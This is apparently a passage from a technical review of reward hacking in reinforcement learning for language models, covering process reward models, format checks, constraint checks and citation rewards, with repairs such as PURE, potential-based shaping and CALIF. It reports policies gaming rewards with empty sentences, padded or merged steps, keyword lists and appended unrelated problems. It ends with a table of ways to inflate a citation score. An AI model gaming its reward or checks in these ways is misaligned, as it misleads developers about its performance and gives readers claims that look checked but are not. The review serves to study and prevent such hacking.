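These incentives don't fully determine what a policy learns. In *VeriGate*, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the product of PRM scores solved only 31.2 percent of a set of grade-school problems, against 71.1 percent for a policy trained on the outcome reward. The product favours short responses, yet the hacked solution printed in the paper is wordy, with neat numbered steps and a basic error. In that case the policy seems to have learned to write the kind of step that the PRM scores highly. The same reward barely lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 92.0 percent against 92.3.

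### Two PRMs and two ways to fail

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two openly available PRMs and combined the step scores according to what each PRM had learned. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so the reward was its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM detects the first error, so the reward was its lowest step score. Both runs used the PRM as the only reward and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition.

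With the Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. The policy had learned to write elaborate, flawed mathematics. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 percent of the gain.

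The other 57 percent of the gain survived a change of wording, but accuracy had hardly moved, so it would be a mistake to read it as better reasoning. Some of it may come from solutions that got further before going wrong, and some may come from habits that rewording doesn't change, such as the order of the steps or the kind of mathematics the policy chose to write.

The Qwen PRM failed faster. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero because the policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is perfect. It closely resembles the openers that the judge wrongly accepted in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, although that judge was comparing final answers rather than scoring steps.

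Tests on fixed solutions had already hinted at the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question, the average score fell by just 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Scores that change so little without the question can't depend much on whether the solution answers it. Other tests were a poorer guide to what would happen in training. Text optimized to inflate scores worked well on the smallest Skywork PRM but not on the Qwen PRM, which the policy later fooled completely.

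The small scale of the training experiment limits what it can show. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. A policy this small also produced little correct work for any reward to reinforce, so exploits competed with almost no correct solutions, as on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems. The runs show that these PRMs are unsafe as the only reward for a weak policy on hard problems, but not how they would behave alongside an outcome reward or with a policy that can solve a fair share of its problems.

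### Clipping, differencing and minimum-form credit

Gao and colleagues proposed two early repairs for the padding problem. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

With $\eta=0.7$, a step that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0, however often the policy repeats it, and an emoji that scores 0.13 gets a reward of −0.57. The second repair, Delta, drops the last step's score and uses the differences between adjacent steps' scores as rewards. Most of the scores cancel in the sum, so the total reward no longer grows with the number of steps. Both repairs stabilized training for several policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

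Neither method gives the policy an incentive to attempt a hard problem. Under Clip, a response of one harmless, empty sentence earns zero, the most any response can earn, while an honest solution with a doubtful step scored at 0.5 earns −0.2. Gao and colleagues always kept the outcome reward, which is the only part of their setup that makes attempting the problem worthwhile. If Tiwari and colleagues had trained their policy on clipped scores alone, the same empty sentence would still have earned the maximum reward.

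Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed reward hacking on the usual way reinforcement learning assigns credit, in which a step's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards. People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues applied that rule to training in a method they call PURE. The worst step and all steps before it receive the lowest score as their credit, and the steps after it receive none.

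In practice PURE uses a softer version, which multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

and then adds up the results in the usual way. Low scores get large weights, and as the setting $T$ approaches zero only the lowest score counts.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from a real training run. The policy planned in the first three steps and then tried to solve a problem about rotating a complex number. In this example, scores below zero mark wrong steps.

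| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE ($T=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
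| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training encourages every planning step and discourages every solving step, including the correct fourth step, so a policy that follows this signal learns to plan and never solve. Under PURE, every step loses credit, as it would with an outcome reward for a wrong answer, and the first wrong step loses the most.

The PRM in these experiments did well on the usual test. From 1,024 answers to each competition problem, it picked a correct one 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for a majority vote. Training on the sum of its scores still collapsed almost immediately. Policies trained with PURE reached about the same accuracy as those trained with an outcome reward, in 30 percent as many training steps.

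PURE did not prevent the opposite failure, in which policies write too little. Cheng and colleagues also describe policies that wrote a single step or none at all, and the Qwen PRM's empty sentence came from a reward based on the minimum. Cheng and colleagues trained their best policy with the PRM plus 10 percent verifiable rewards, which check the final answer, and it averaged 53.3 percent on five math benchmarks. A few such checks can help a lot, because an empty sentence never contains the right answer. But in some runs the answer check accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training then collapsed within five updates.

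### Why potential-based shaping cancels padding

Reinforcement learning has an older answer to the same problem. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply their result to reasoning steps. Let $s_t$ be the question together with the solution up to step $t$, and let $\Phi(s_t)$, the potential, be any score of how promising that text is. A PRM could supply it. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential,

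$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. For language models it is usually 1. Over a whole response of $T$ steps the extra rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. A step that leaves the potential unchanged receives no reward. A loop that lowers the potential and then raises it back to its starting value also receives no net reward.

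The first and last potentials remain. $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question, which the policy cannot change. $\Phi(s_T)$ is riskier, because the policy could still earn a bonus by ending with text that the PRM scores highly. The developer prevents this by setting the potential of every finished response to the same value, normally zero.

Suppose that the PRM gives the bare question 0.3 and that two useful steps raise the potential to 0.5 and then 0.8.

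| Response | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two useful steps, then finish | +0.2, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Two useful steps, four of padding, then finish | +0.2, +0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Finish at once | −0.3 | −0.3 |

All three totals are equal, so neither padding nor silence pays. Whatever advantage a response has must come from the outcome reward.

The proof requires the potential to depend only on the question and the text so far, and the discount in the formula to match the one used in training. The potential must also stay fixed, so covering a PRM that the developer retrains during the run would require a further argument. The result preserves any flaws in the original reward, so if the answer check accepts gibberish, gibberish remains optimal. The proof also concerns only the best possible policy and doesn't establish where a training run of a few hundred steps will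 stop.

The basic version of GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a shift of −0.3 in every total cancels out. The shaped reward is safe there because it has no effect. It can help only when the algorithm credits each step separately, so that a step that raised the potential gets more credit than one that lowered it.

### Adding a PRM to an outcome reward

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, extended this kind of guarantee to policies that learn from a PRM and an outcome reward together. Their simpler method, an adaptation of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the average step score of a response from each of its step scores:

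$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F.$$

The adjusted scores of any response add up to zero. A response whose steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.7, so its steps earn +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. The PRM can still give the weak step a lower score, but it can't give one response a higher total than another.

Their other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts step rewards in only two cases. It lowers those of a wrong answer when they would raise the response's overall score to the level of the best right answer, and it raises those of a right answer when they would reduce its overall score.

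Forbes and colleagues tested both on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, in which every line of reasoning is labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the solution with the highest total reward. When they simply added the labels to the outcome reward, about 30 percent of the top-scoring solutions were wrong. Wrong top-scoring solutions made up 3.2 percent of all solutions, and right ones made up 7.4 percent.

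With Gao and colleagues' Delta, wrong winners made up 13.5 percent of all solutions and right winners 51.6 percent. About 21 percent of winners were therefore wrong, a lower share than with the plain sum but still far from safe. This is probably because differencing leaves part of the PRM's scoring in the total, and in these data a single label counts as much as a right answer. With GRM and ADOPS, no wrong answer won.

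That result follows almost directly from the formulas, since GRM removes the PRM from the total. It confirms that, in these data, the methods take away the incentive to hack. The researchers did not train a policy, so the test does not show whether a policy could still learn anything useful from the PRM after the correction.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues changed what the PRM predicts. Their method, conditional reward modeling, trains it to output $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is where the solution goes irreparably wrong, given that it was still on track before. The probability that the solution is on track after step $t$ is then

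$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

If the potential is $\log S(t)$, step $t$ gets the reward $\log(1-h(t))$. Over the whole response, these rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, where $S(T)$ is the PRM's estimated probability that the final answer is right. The PRM is trained to raise $S(T)$ for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, so its step scores have to agree with the outcome.

No step can earn more than zero, so padding a solution cannot raise its total reward, but writing very little still might. Ten steps with a 2 percent risk each lower the total by about 0.20, while one harmless sentence with the same risk lowers it by 0.02. The 1999 guarantee does not prevent this, because the main version of the method uses no outcome reward that shaping could preserve and does not set the final potential to a constant. The policy is maximizing the PRM's score for its finished solution.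 If the method resists hacking, it must be because the PRM correctly predicts that an empty solution will not end in a right answer.

Conditional reward modeling did resist hacking in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model against several PRMs with no answer checks. With an ordinary PRM, the reward rose sharply, accuracy fell, and the responses filled with repetition. One policy made an error in a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" over and over. The training added up step rewards, which encourages this kind of padding. With conditional reward modeling, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 77.8 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the ordinary PRM, 76.0 for PURE and 76.2 for an outcome reward alone.

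Larger gaps on smaller tests are weaker evidence. On the 2024 AIME, the method scored 43.3 percent, against 30.0 percent for the outcome reward, a difference of four problems. Adding the outcome reward to the method lowered its score to 33.3 percent.

The ablations help explain why it works. When the researchers took the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which also makes every reward zero or negative, the responses shrank and accuracy stayed low. So the logarithm alone is not enough, and the link to the outcome in the PRM's training seems to matter. But the responses also shrank when the researchers kept the new PRM and used $1-h(t)$ as the reward, without the logarithm. Those rewards are positive, so summing them should have encouraged padding. The sign of the step rewards evidently doesn't determine how a policy will fail.

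### From DeepSeek-R1 to SPARK

DeepSeek-R1, the best-known reasoning model of early 2025, learned to reason from outcome rewards, without PRMs. Cheng and colleagues note that its developers classed PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. They also cite the DeepSeek-R1 report for the central objection to PRMs, that training a policy against a neural network's scores can lead to reward hacking. A program that compares an answer with a known solution gives the policy much less to exploit.

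Such a program needs a known solution, but many tasks don't have one. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a PRM without any reference answers. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems. A second model checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the results to write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They tested how well PRMs found the first wrong step, using a score that balances missed errors against false alarms. A version trained on these labels scored 67.5, slightly above the 66.4 of one whose training labels came from a checker that could see the right answers.

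A policy still learned to exploit it. In the first runs, the reward was the final verdict alone, and within 50 to 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem, fail, and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds whose correct answer was 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix, and the PRM gave the response the maximum score. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward unless the response had exactly one marked answer, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

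Rewarding individual steps opened further loopholes. One formula based 40 percent of the reward on the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, which a policy can raise by padding its solutions. If four of five steps are correct, the share is 0.80, and splitting those four into fourteen raises it to 0.93. The policy learned to split steps this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later used 39 for the same problem, spreading simple additions over several lines.

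Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. The policy began to put its whole solution into one step.

The setup behind the main results mostly avoids the problem of combining step scores. The reward depends only on the PRM's final verdict, subject to the format rules, and the PRM's comments on the steps serve as its reasoning towards that verdict. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 47.4 percent on six math benchmarks, against 43.9 percent with an outcome reward based on the known answers. When the PRM was not asked to explain each verdict, the average was 44.1 percent. These gains come from mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers afterwards. The method has not been tested on the tasks without reference answers that motivated the work.

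Rahman and colleagues also used the step verdicts without adding them to the reward. They applied a response's advantage only to the steps the PRM had marked correct if it was positive, and only to the steps marked incorrect if it was negative. This raised average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 41.1 percent with the verdict-only reward to 44.0 percent, the best result of any reward formula they compared. The method needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the solutions grew so long that the PRM missed most of their errors.

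## Format and structure checks

A program can almost always tell correctly whether a response closes its tags, calls a tool correctly or stays within a word limit. These checks are more reliable than a process reward model, which can misjudge a step, but a response can pass them without containing anything useful.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tags closed and in order | Software can find the thinking, the queries and the answer | An empty passage of thinking |
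| Valid tool call | The tool will run | A query on an unrelated subject |
| Parsable answer | A program can compare it with the reference answer | A guess |
| Minimum word count | The response is long enough | The same few words repeated |

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes the program that checked the search agent's format. The program counts the opening and closing tags, then goes through them in order. The agent must think before every search, after every set of results and before its answer, and it may write nothing outside the tags. The program doesn't check the text inside the tags and skips any part that is empty, so a response consisting of an empty thought and an empty answer is valid.

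A check that only requires tags passes every empty thought that has them, but it passes careful ones too. An exploit spreads only if it passes more often than the average response, so empty text has little advantage under this check. It has a large advantage under a rule such as "use no word twice", because almost any proper answer breaks that rule.

### The Search-R1 checkpoint trained with a format reward

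Jin and colleagues added a format reward to Search-R1's outcome reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards were as follows.

| | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 |

The researchers tried format weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one that performed best. Any weight above 0.5 would reward a well-formatted wrong answer more than a correct answer in a broken format. They trained the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average.

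Zhou and colleagues later compared the resulting checkpoint with the one trained on answers alone, on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the thinking was grounded in the retrieved text and whether each query followed from the thinking before it. They scored answers with the same string match they had used in their training reward.

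| Share of cases | Natural Questions, answers only | Natural Questions, with format reward | HotpotQA, answers only | HotpotQA, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.436 |
| Query follows from thinking | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Thinking uses retrieved text | 0.685 | 0.241 | 0.564 | 0.236 |
| Answer appears in thinking | 0.808 | 0.032 | 0.774 | 0.122 |

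Accuracy was practically the same, but the written reasoning had largely lost its connection to both the evidence and the answer. Both judges measured a large drop in grounding, though its exact size is uncertain. Grounding fell from 0.712 to 0.339 on Natural Questions according to the smaller judge that Zhou and colleagues trained, but the two judges agreed on only 73 percent of the format-trained checkpoint's passages, compared with 88 percent for the other checkpoint.

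The researchers also read the responses. After receiving search results, the format-trained policy often wrote a thought such as "I need to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics" and immediately searched again. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and the system forced it to answer. Its last thought was therefore still a plan to search, which would explain why the answer so rarely appeared there. Since accuracy held up, the policy was presumably still using the retrieved text, which stays in its context, even though it didn't write down what it had found.

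The format reward probably contributed to this. It required a thought after every set of results, but a thought that only restated the question was enough. It didn't reward extra searches, though, so it doesn't directly explain why the policy kept searching. The answers-only run didn't reward grounded reasoning either, so the policy could have lost the habit there too. The comparison also uses only one run of each kind, and the two may have trained for different lengths of time because Jin and colleagues kept the last usable checkpoint when a run collapsed. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that a format reward can potentially break the consistency of the reasoning. Establishing that it does would require several runs with and without the reward.

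### Training on instructions that code can check

Controlled evidence comes from a related check that grades the whole response rather than intermediate outputs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 requests with added constraints, such as a required number of pronouns or a fixed ratio of statements to questions, each checked by a short Python function. The researchers also trained policies with GRPO on a separate set of such constraints, with a reward for each constraint a response satisfied.

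Training an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares responses to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by no more than 2.3 points, so the model kept most of its abilities but became worse at answering ordinary requests.

In one example, the policy was asked to find the price cut that would maximize a flower shop's profit. The response had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The policy repeated those five words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers.

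Some loss of quality is acceptable when a model follows an awkward instruction, so a lower quality score does not prove reward hacking. For example, one constraint that Pyatkin and colleagues describe requires each word of a summary to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and even an excellent writer would produce a poor summary under that rule.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of checks. On average, the share of IFBench constraints satisfied rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on requests where the original model had failed the check and the trained one passed, but it also fell by 1.26 points where both had passed. The original models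 had already satisfied those constraints with better answers, so the constraints themselves can't account for that loss.

Quality fell most on the hardest checks, which were constraints on word choice. The original models seldom satisfied these constraints, and they brought the largest gain in compliance along with much shorter responses. This fits the point about empty text, since a shorter response has fewer words that could break a rule.

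Much stronger models give similar responses. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and its answer averaged 9.33 from three judges. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which averaged 2.00 but received full credit from IFBench. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well without the constraints. These are finished models with different training histories, so comparing them can't show what caused the pattern. The developers of the open OLMo 3 family released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and in all three pairs the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the change may not be due to constraint training alone.

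### Adding a signal for quality

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a preference reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the preference model's score, the combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

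The threshold of 7 is about the preference model's average score. If satisfying a constraint is worth 1, a good response that satisfies it earns 2, and a list of keywords that satisfies it earns 0.5. The list still earns more than a response that fails the check, but much less than the good response.

This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. The IFBench score was 30, so the policy kept only about a quarter of the gain that training on the checks alone had produced. A preference model is also a learned scorer with its own flaws, and formatting can inflate its scores as it does those of other judges.

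Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal that needed no second model. They reasoned that a list of keywords is an improbable reply to a question about flower prices, so the original policy should assign it a low probability when the prompt leaves out the constraints. For a request $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

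where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. The obvious reward adds a bonus that grows with this likelihood. The policy learned to exploit that too, by writing long, repetitive text, in which each next word is easy to predict. Only 18 percent of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71 percent before training.

Their method, CALIF, pays a fixed bonus within a band instead. Before training, the original policy answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper limits. If $r$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

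$$R=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ r+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1 \text{ or } r=0.\end{cases}$$

If $\ell_0$ is above $\ell_1$, which is unusual, there is no bonus. A keyword list falls below the band and gets no bonus, while repetitive text falls above it and gets no reward at all. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show the effect of each limit.

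| Reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 34.6 percent and quality slightly, to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of that from training on the checks alone, but some of that larger gain came from responses that nobody would want. On benchmarks that grade responses against detailed criteria, policies trained with CALIF improved on their original versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for policies trained on the checks alone.

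A stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy, the standard way to limit such drift, was not enough. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with the penalty strength that preserved quality raised constraint satisfaction by less than one point.

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood band with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge. Quality was higher than with CALIF on both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but constraint satisfaction was two to three percentage points lower. The quality comparison favours the judge because the final evaluation used the same scoring prompt as the judge did in training.

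*VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with a language-model verifier. On IFEval, an older benchmark of code-checked constraints, policies trained with both scored 84.5, compared with 74.7 for code alone and 76.2 for the language model alone. On CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, the language model alone (73.0) did as well as the combination (72.0). These scores measure instruction following, so they don't show whether the second verifier prevented empty answers.

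### Where format rewards help

An agent that can't write a valid search call gets no search results, and an outcome reward alone gives it little chance to learn to write one. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, adding a format reward helped a 3-billion-parameter base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its average accuracy rose from 30.3 to 38.9 percent with PPO and from 31.2 to 38.2 percent with GRPO. The largest gains came on questions that require several facts. On one such set, Bamboogle, accuracy rose from 8.8 to 32.3 percent with PPO.

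The benefit was less reliable for instruction-tuned models, whose accuracy rose in only three of six comparisons, against five of six for base models. The researchers chose the best format weight for each model size, so small gains may partly reflect that choice. In the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that Zhou and colleagues examined, the format reward raised accuracy by an average of just 0.3 percentage points, which did little to offset the loss of readable reasoning.

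*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports training an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with three rewards. The first gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second used F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The third also used F1, but gave 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shared no words with the reference. The researchers trained the model with each reward on three random seeds and compared the best checkpoints from the first 180 steps. Before training, the model averaged 9.2 percent exact matches across seven question sets.

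| Reward | Average exact match (%) | Range across seeds | Multi-fact questions left unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1 | 24.9–30.1 | 22.8 |
| F1 | 30.5 | 28.3–31.8 | 12.7 |
| F1 with 0.1 for format | 30.7 | 29.2–32.2 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from partial credit. The format reward helped the policy finish its answers, but it changed accuracy by +0.9 points with two seeds and −1.0 with the third. The study did not test a format reward combined with exact match. The format reward might matter most there, since exact match often gives every response in a group the same zero. Jin and colleagues used that combination when they got their large gains with the 3-billion-parameter base model.

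The advantage over exact match is uncertain. Jayadas and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on the test questions, and 180 steps is little more than half a pass through the training data. In the one exact-match run that continued to 310 steps, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 31.8 percent. Training with exact match may only be slower at first, though faster early progress can still be useful when training is expensive.

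The format bonus also makes the training reward harder to interpret. At the first measurement, 4.5 to 4.8 percent of training responses were exact matches under all three rewards, but the average reward was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with F1 and 0.113 with the format bonus. Later, with the third seed, the policy trained with the format bonus had the highest peak reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches.

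## Citation checks

A format check can confirm that a response contains a citation in the right tags, but not that the cited source is useful. Citation checks cover up to six further requirements, and a policy can pass the check for each one without meeting the next.

| Question | Usual check | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program looks it up in a database | A well-known paper that the policy cites from memory |
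| Did the policy retrieve it? | A program looks for its identifier among the search results | A search result on an unrelated subject |
| Is it relevant to the claim? | A judge compares the two | A source on the right subject that doesn't state the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | A judge compares the two | A well-supported claim that no reader would have doubted |
| Did the claim need a citation? | A judge reads the claim | A source that the policy found after settling on its answer |
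| Did the source shape the answer? | A researcher changes or removes the source and compares the answers | A source that is itself wrong |

A system can settle the first two questions by design. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find the source for a passage whose citation they had removed. The agent can select only papers it has retrieved from a scholarly index, so it cannot invent a reference. It still picked the originally cited paper for only 59.8 percent of passages. Some of its other choices may have been reasonable, since reviewers found a plausible alternative source for 15 of the 100 passages they audited.

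The researchers also tried a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving the right paper, whether or not the agent then selected it. With 350 training examples, accuracy was 52.0 percent with the bonus and 59.8 percent without it. With 1,000 examples, the two were nearly equal, at 58.3 and 59.0 percent. The lower accuracy in the smaller experiment doesn't look like reward hacking, because an agent that exploited the bonus would have retrieved the right paper more often. This one retrieved it less often than the agent trained without the bonus (62.5 against 68.1 percent).

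### The DR Tulu citation reward

The reward that Shao and colleagues used for their research agent, DR Tulu, covers every question in the table except the last. The system extracts the claims from a response and notes which snippets, if any, each claim cites. The format term, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of cited identifiers that the policy retrieved, or zero if the response has no citations.

The next two terms come from a judge. In general, citation recall measures how many of the claims that need support have it, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are relevant. Shao and colleagues compute both for each claim $c$:

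- Recall, $r(c)$, is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needed none and 0 otherwise.
- Precision, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. The judge gives one verdict on all the snippets for a claim joined together. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The F1 score combines the two,

$$f(c)=\frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)},$$

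and is zero when both are zero. The citation reward is then

$$R_{\text{cit}}=0.6\,\bar f+0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f(c)$ over all claims.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, citation needed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
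| Uncited, no citation needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a response makes five claims that need citations. Each claim cites a snippet that the policy retrieved, but none of the snippets supports its claim, so every F1 score is zero, even if the snippets are on the right subject. But every identifier resolves, so the format term is 1 and the response earns $0.6\times 0+0.4\times 1=0.4$.

The policy would have received no reward if it had left the same five claims uncited. When it can't find support for a claim, it therefore gets more reward for attaching a useless snippet than for leaving the claim visibly unsupported. This is worse for the reader, because the claim now looks as if someone has checked it.

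GRPO limits this incentive. Once all eight responses to a question cite only retrieved snippets, each earns the same 0.4 from the format term, and their rewards differ only by F1. The format term can therefore teach a policy only to stop inventing identifiers and to add citations to unsupported claims.

The model's citations supported its claims better after reinforcement learning. On ScholarQA, a benchmark of scientific literature questions, its citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The benchmark used a different judge from the one in training. The score for covering the required content also rose, from 81.4 to 92.4, so the model didn't improve its citations by leaving that content out.

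It is less clear how much of this came from the citation reward. In the branched run described earlier, both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps. After another 650 steps, the branch that kept the reward scored 86.4 on ScholarQA, and the branch without it scored 86.7. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the reward's effect early in training.

### Ways to game a citation reward

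The F1 term is harder to satisfy than the format term, but a policy can raise it without finding better evidence. For example, a response with four cited claims, two fully supported and two unsupported, gets an average F1 of 0.5 and a reward of 0.70 under the DR Tulu formula. The table shows the reward this response would get after some changes.

| Change to the response | Average F1 | Reward | Evidence from training |
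|---|---|---|---|
| Cite every retrieved snippet, giving the two weak claims partial support | 0.83 | 0.90 | Only anticipated by designers |
| Replace the two weak claims with sentences copied from snippets | 1.00 | 1.00 | Named as a hack, with no measured rate |
| Add four claims that need no citation | 0.75 | 0.85 | None; it follows from the formula |
| Split each supported claim into three | 0.75 | 0.85 | Observed for reasoning steps |
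| Drop the two weak claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | Observed in an extreme form, with a reward for abstaining |

A model can score well by citing everything because the judge gives one verdict on the joined snippets. If only one of ten snippets supports the claim, the judge may well rate them all relevant as a group, so the model isn't penalized for the other nine. Scoring each citation separately would lower precision to one in ten.

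Adding easy claims raises the citation score because a claim that needs no citation earns full marks. A response with ten claims, nine of them common knowledge and the tenth with one useless citation, would score 0.94. In DR Tulu, a response that left out what the question asked for would lose marks on the separate rubric score, so a model is more likely to pad a real answer with easy claims than to write nothing else.

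An answer in the DR Tulu paper, to a question about a variant of a human gene, shows what easily supported claims might look like. The model makes its main points outside the citation tags, then adds short tagged statements, for example that a certain registry lists the variant. These are easy to support because they only restate what the source contains. One answer isn't enough to show that the citation reward caused this habit, and the model may have learned it from the example answers it imitated before reinforcement learning.

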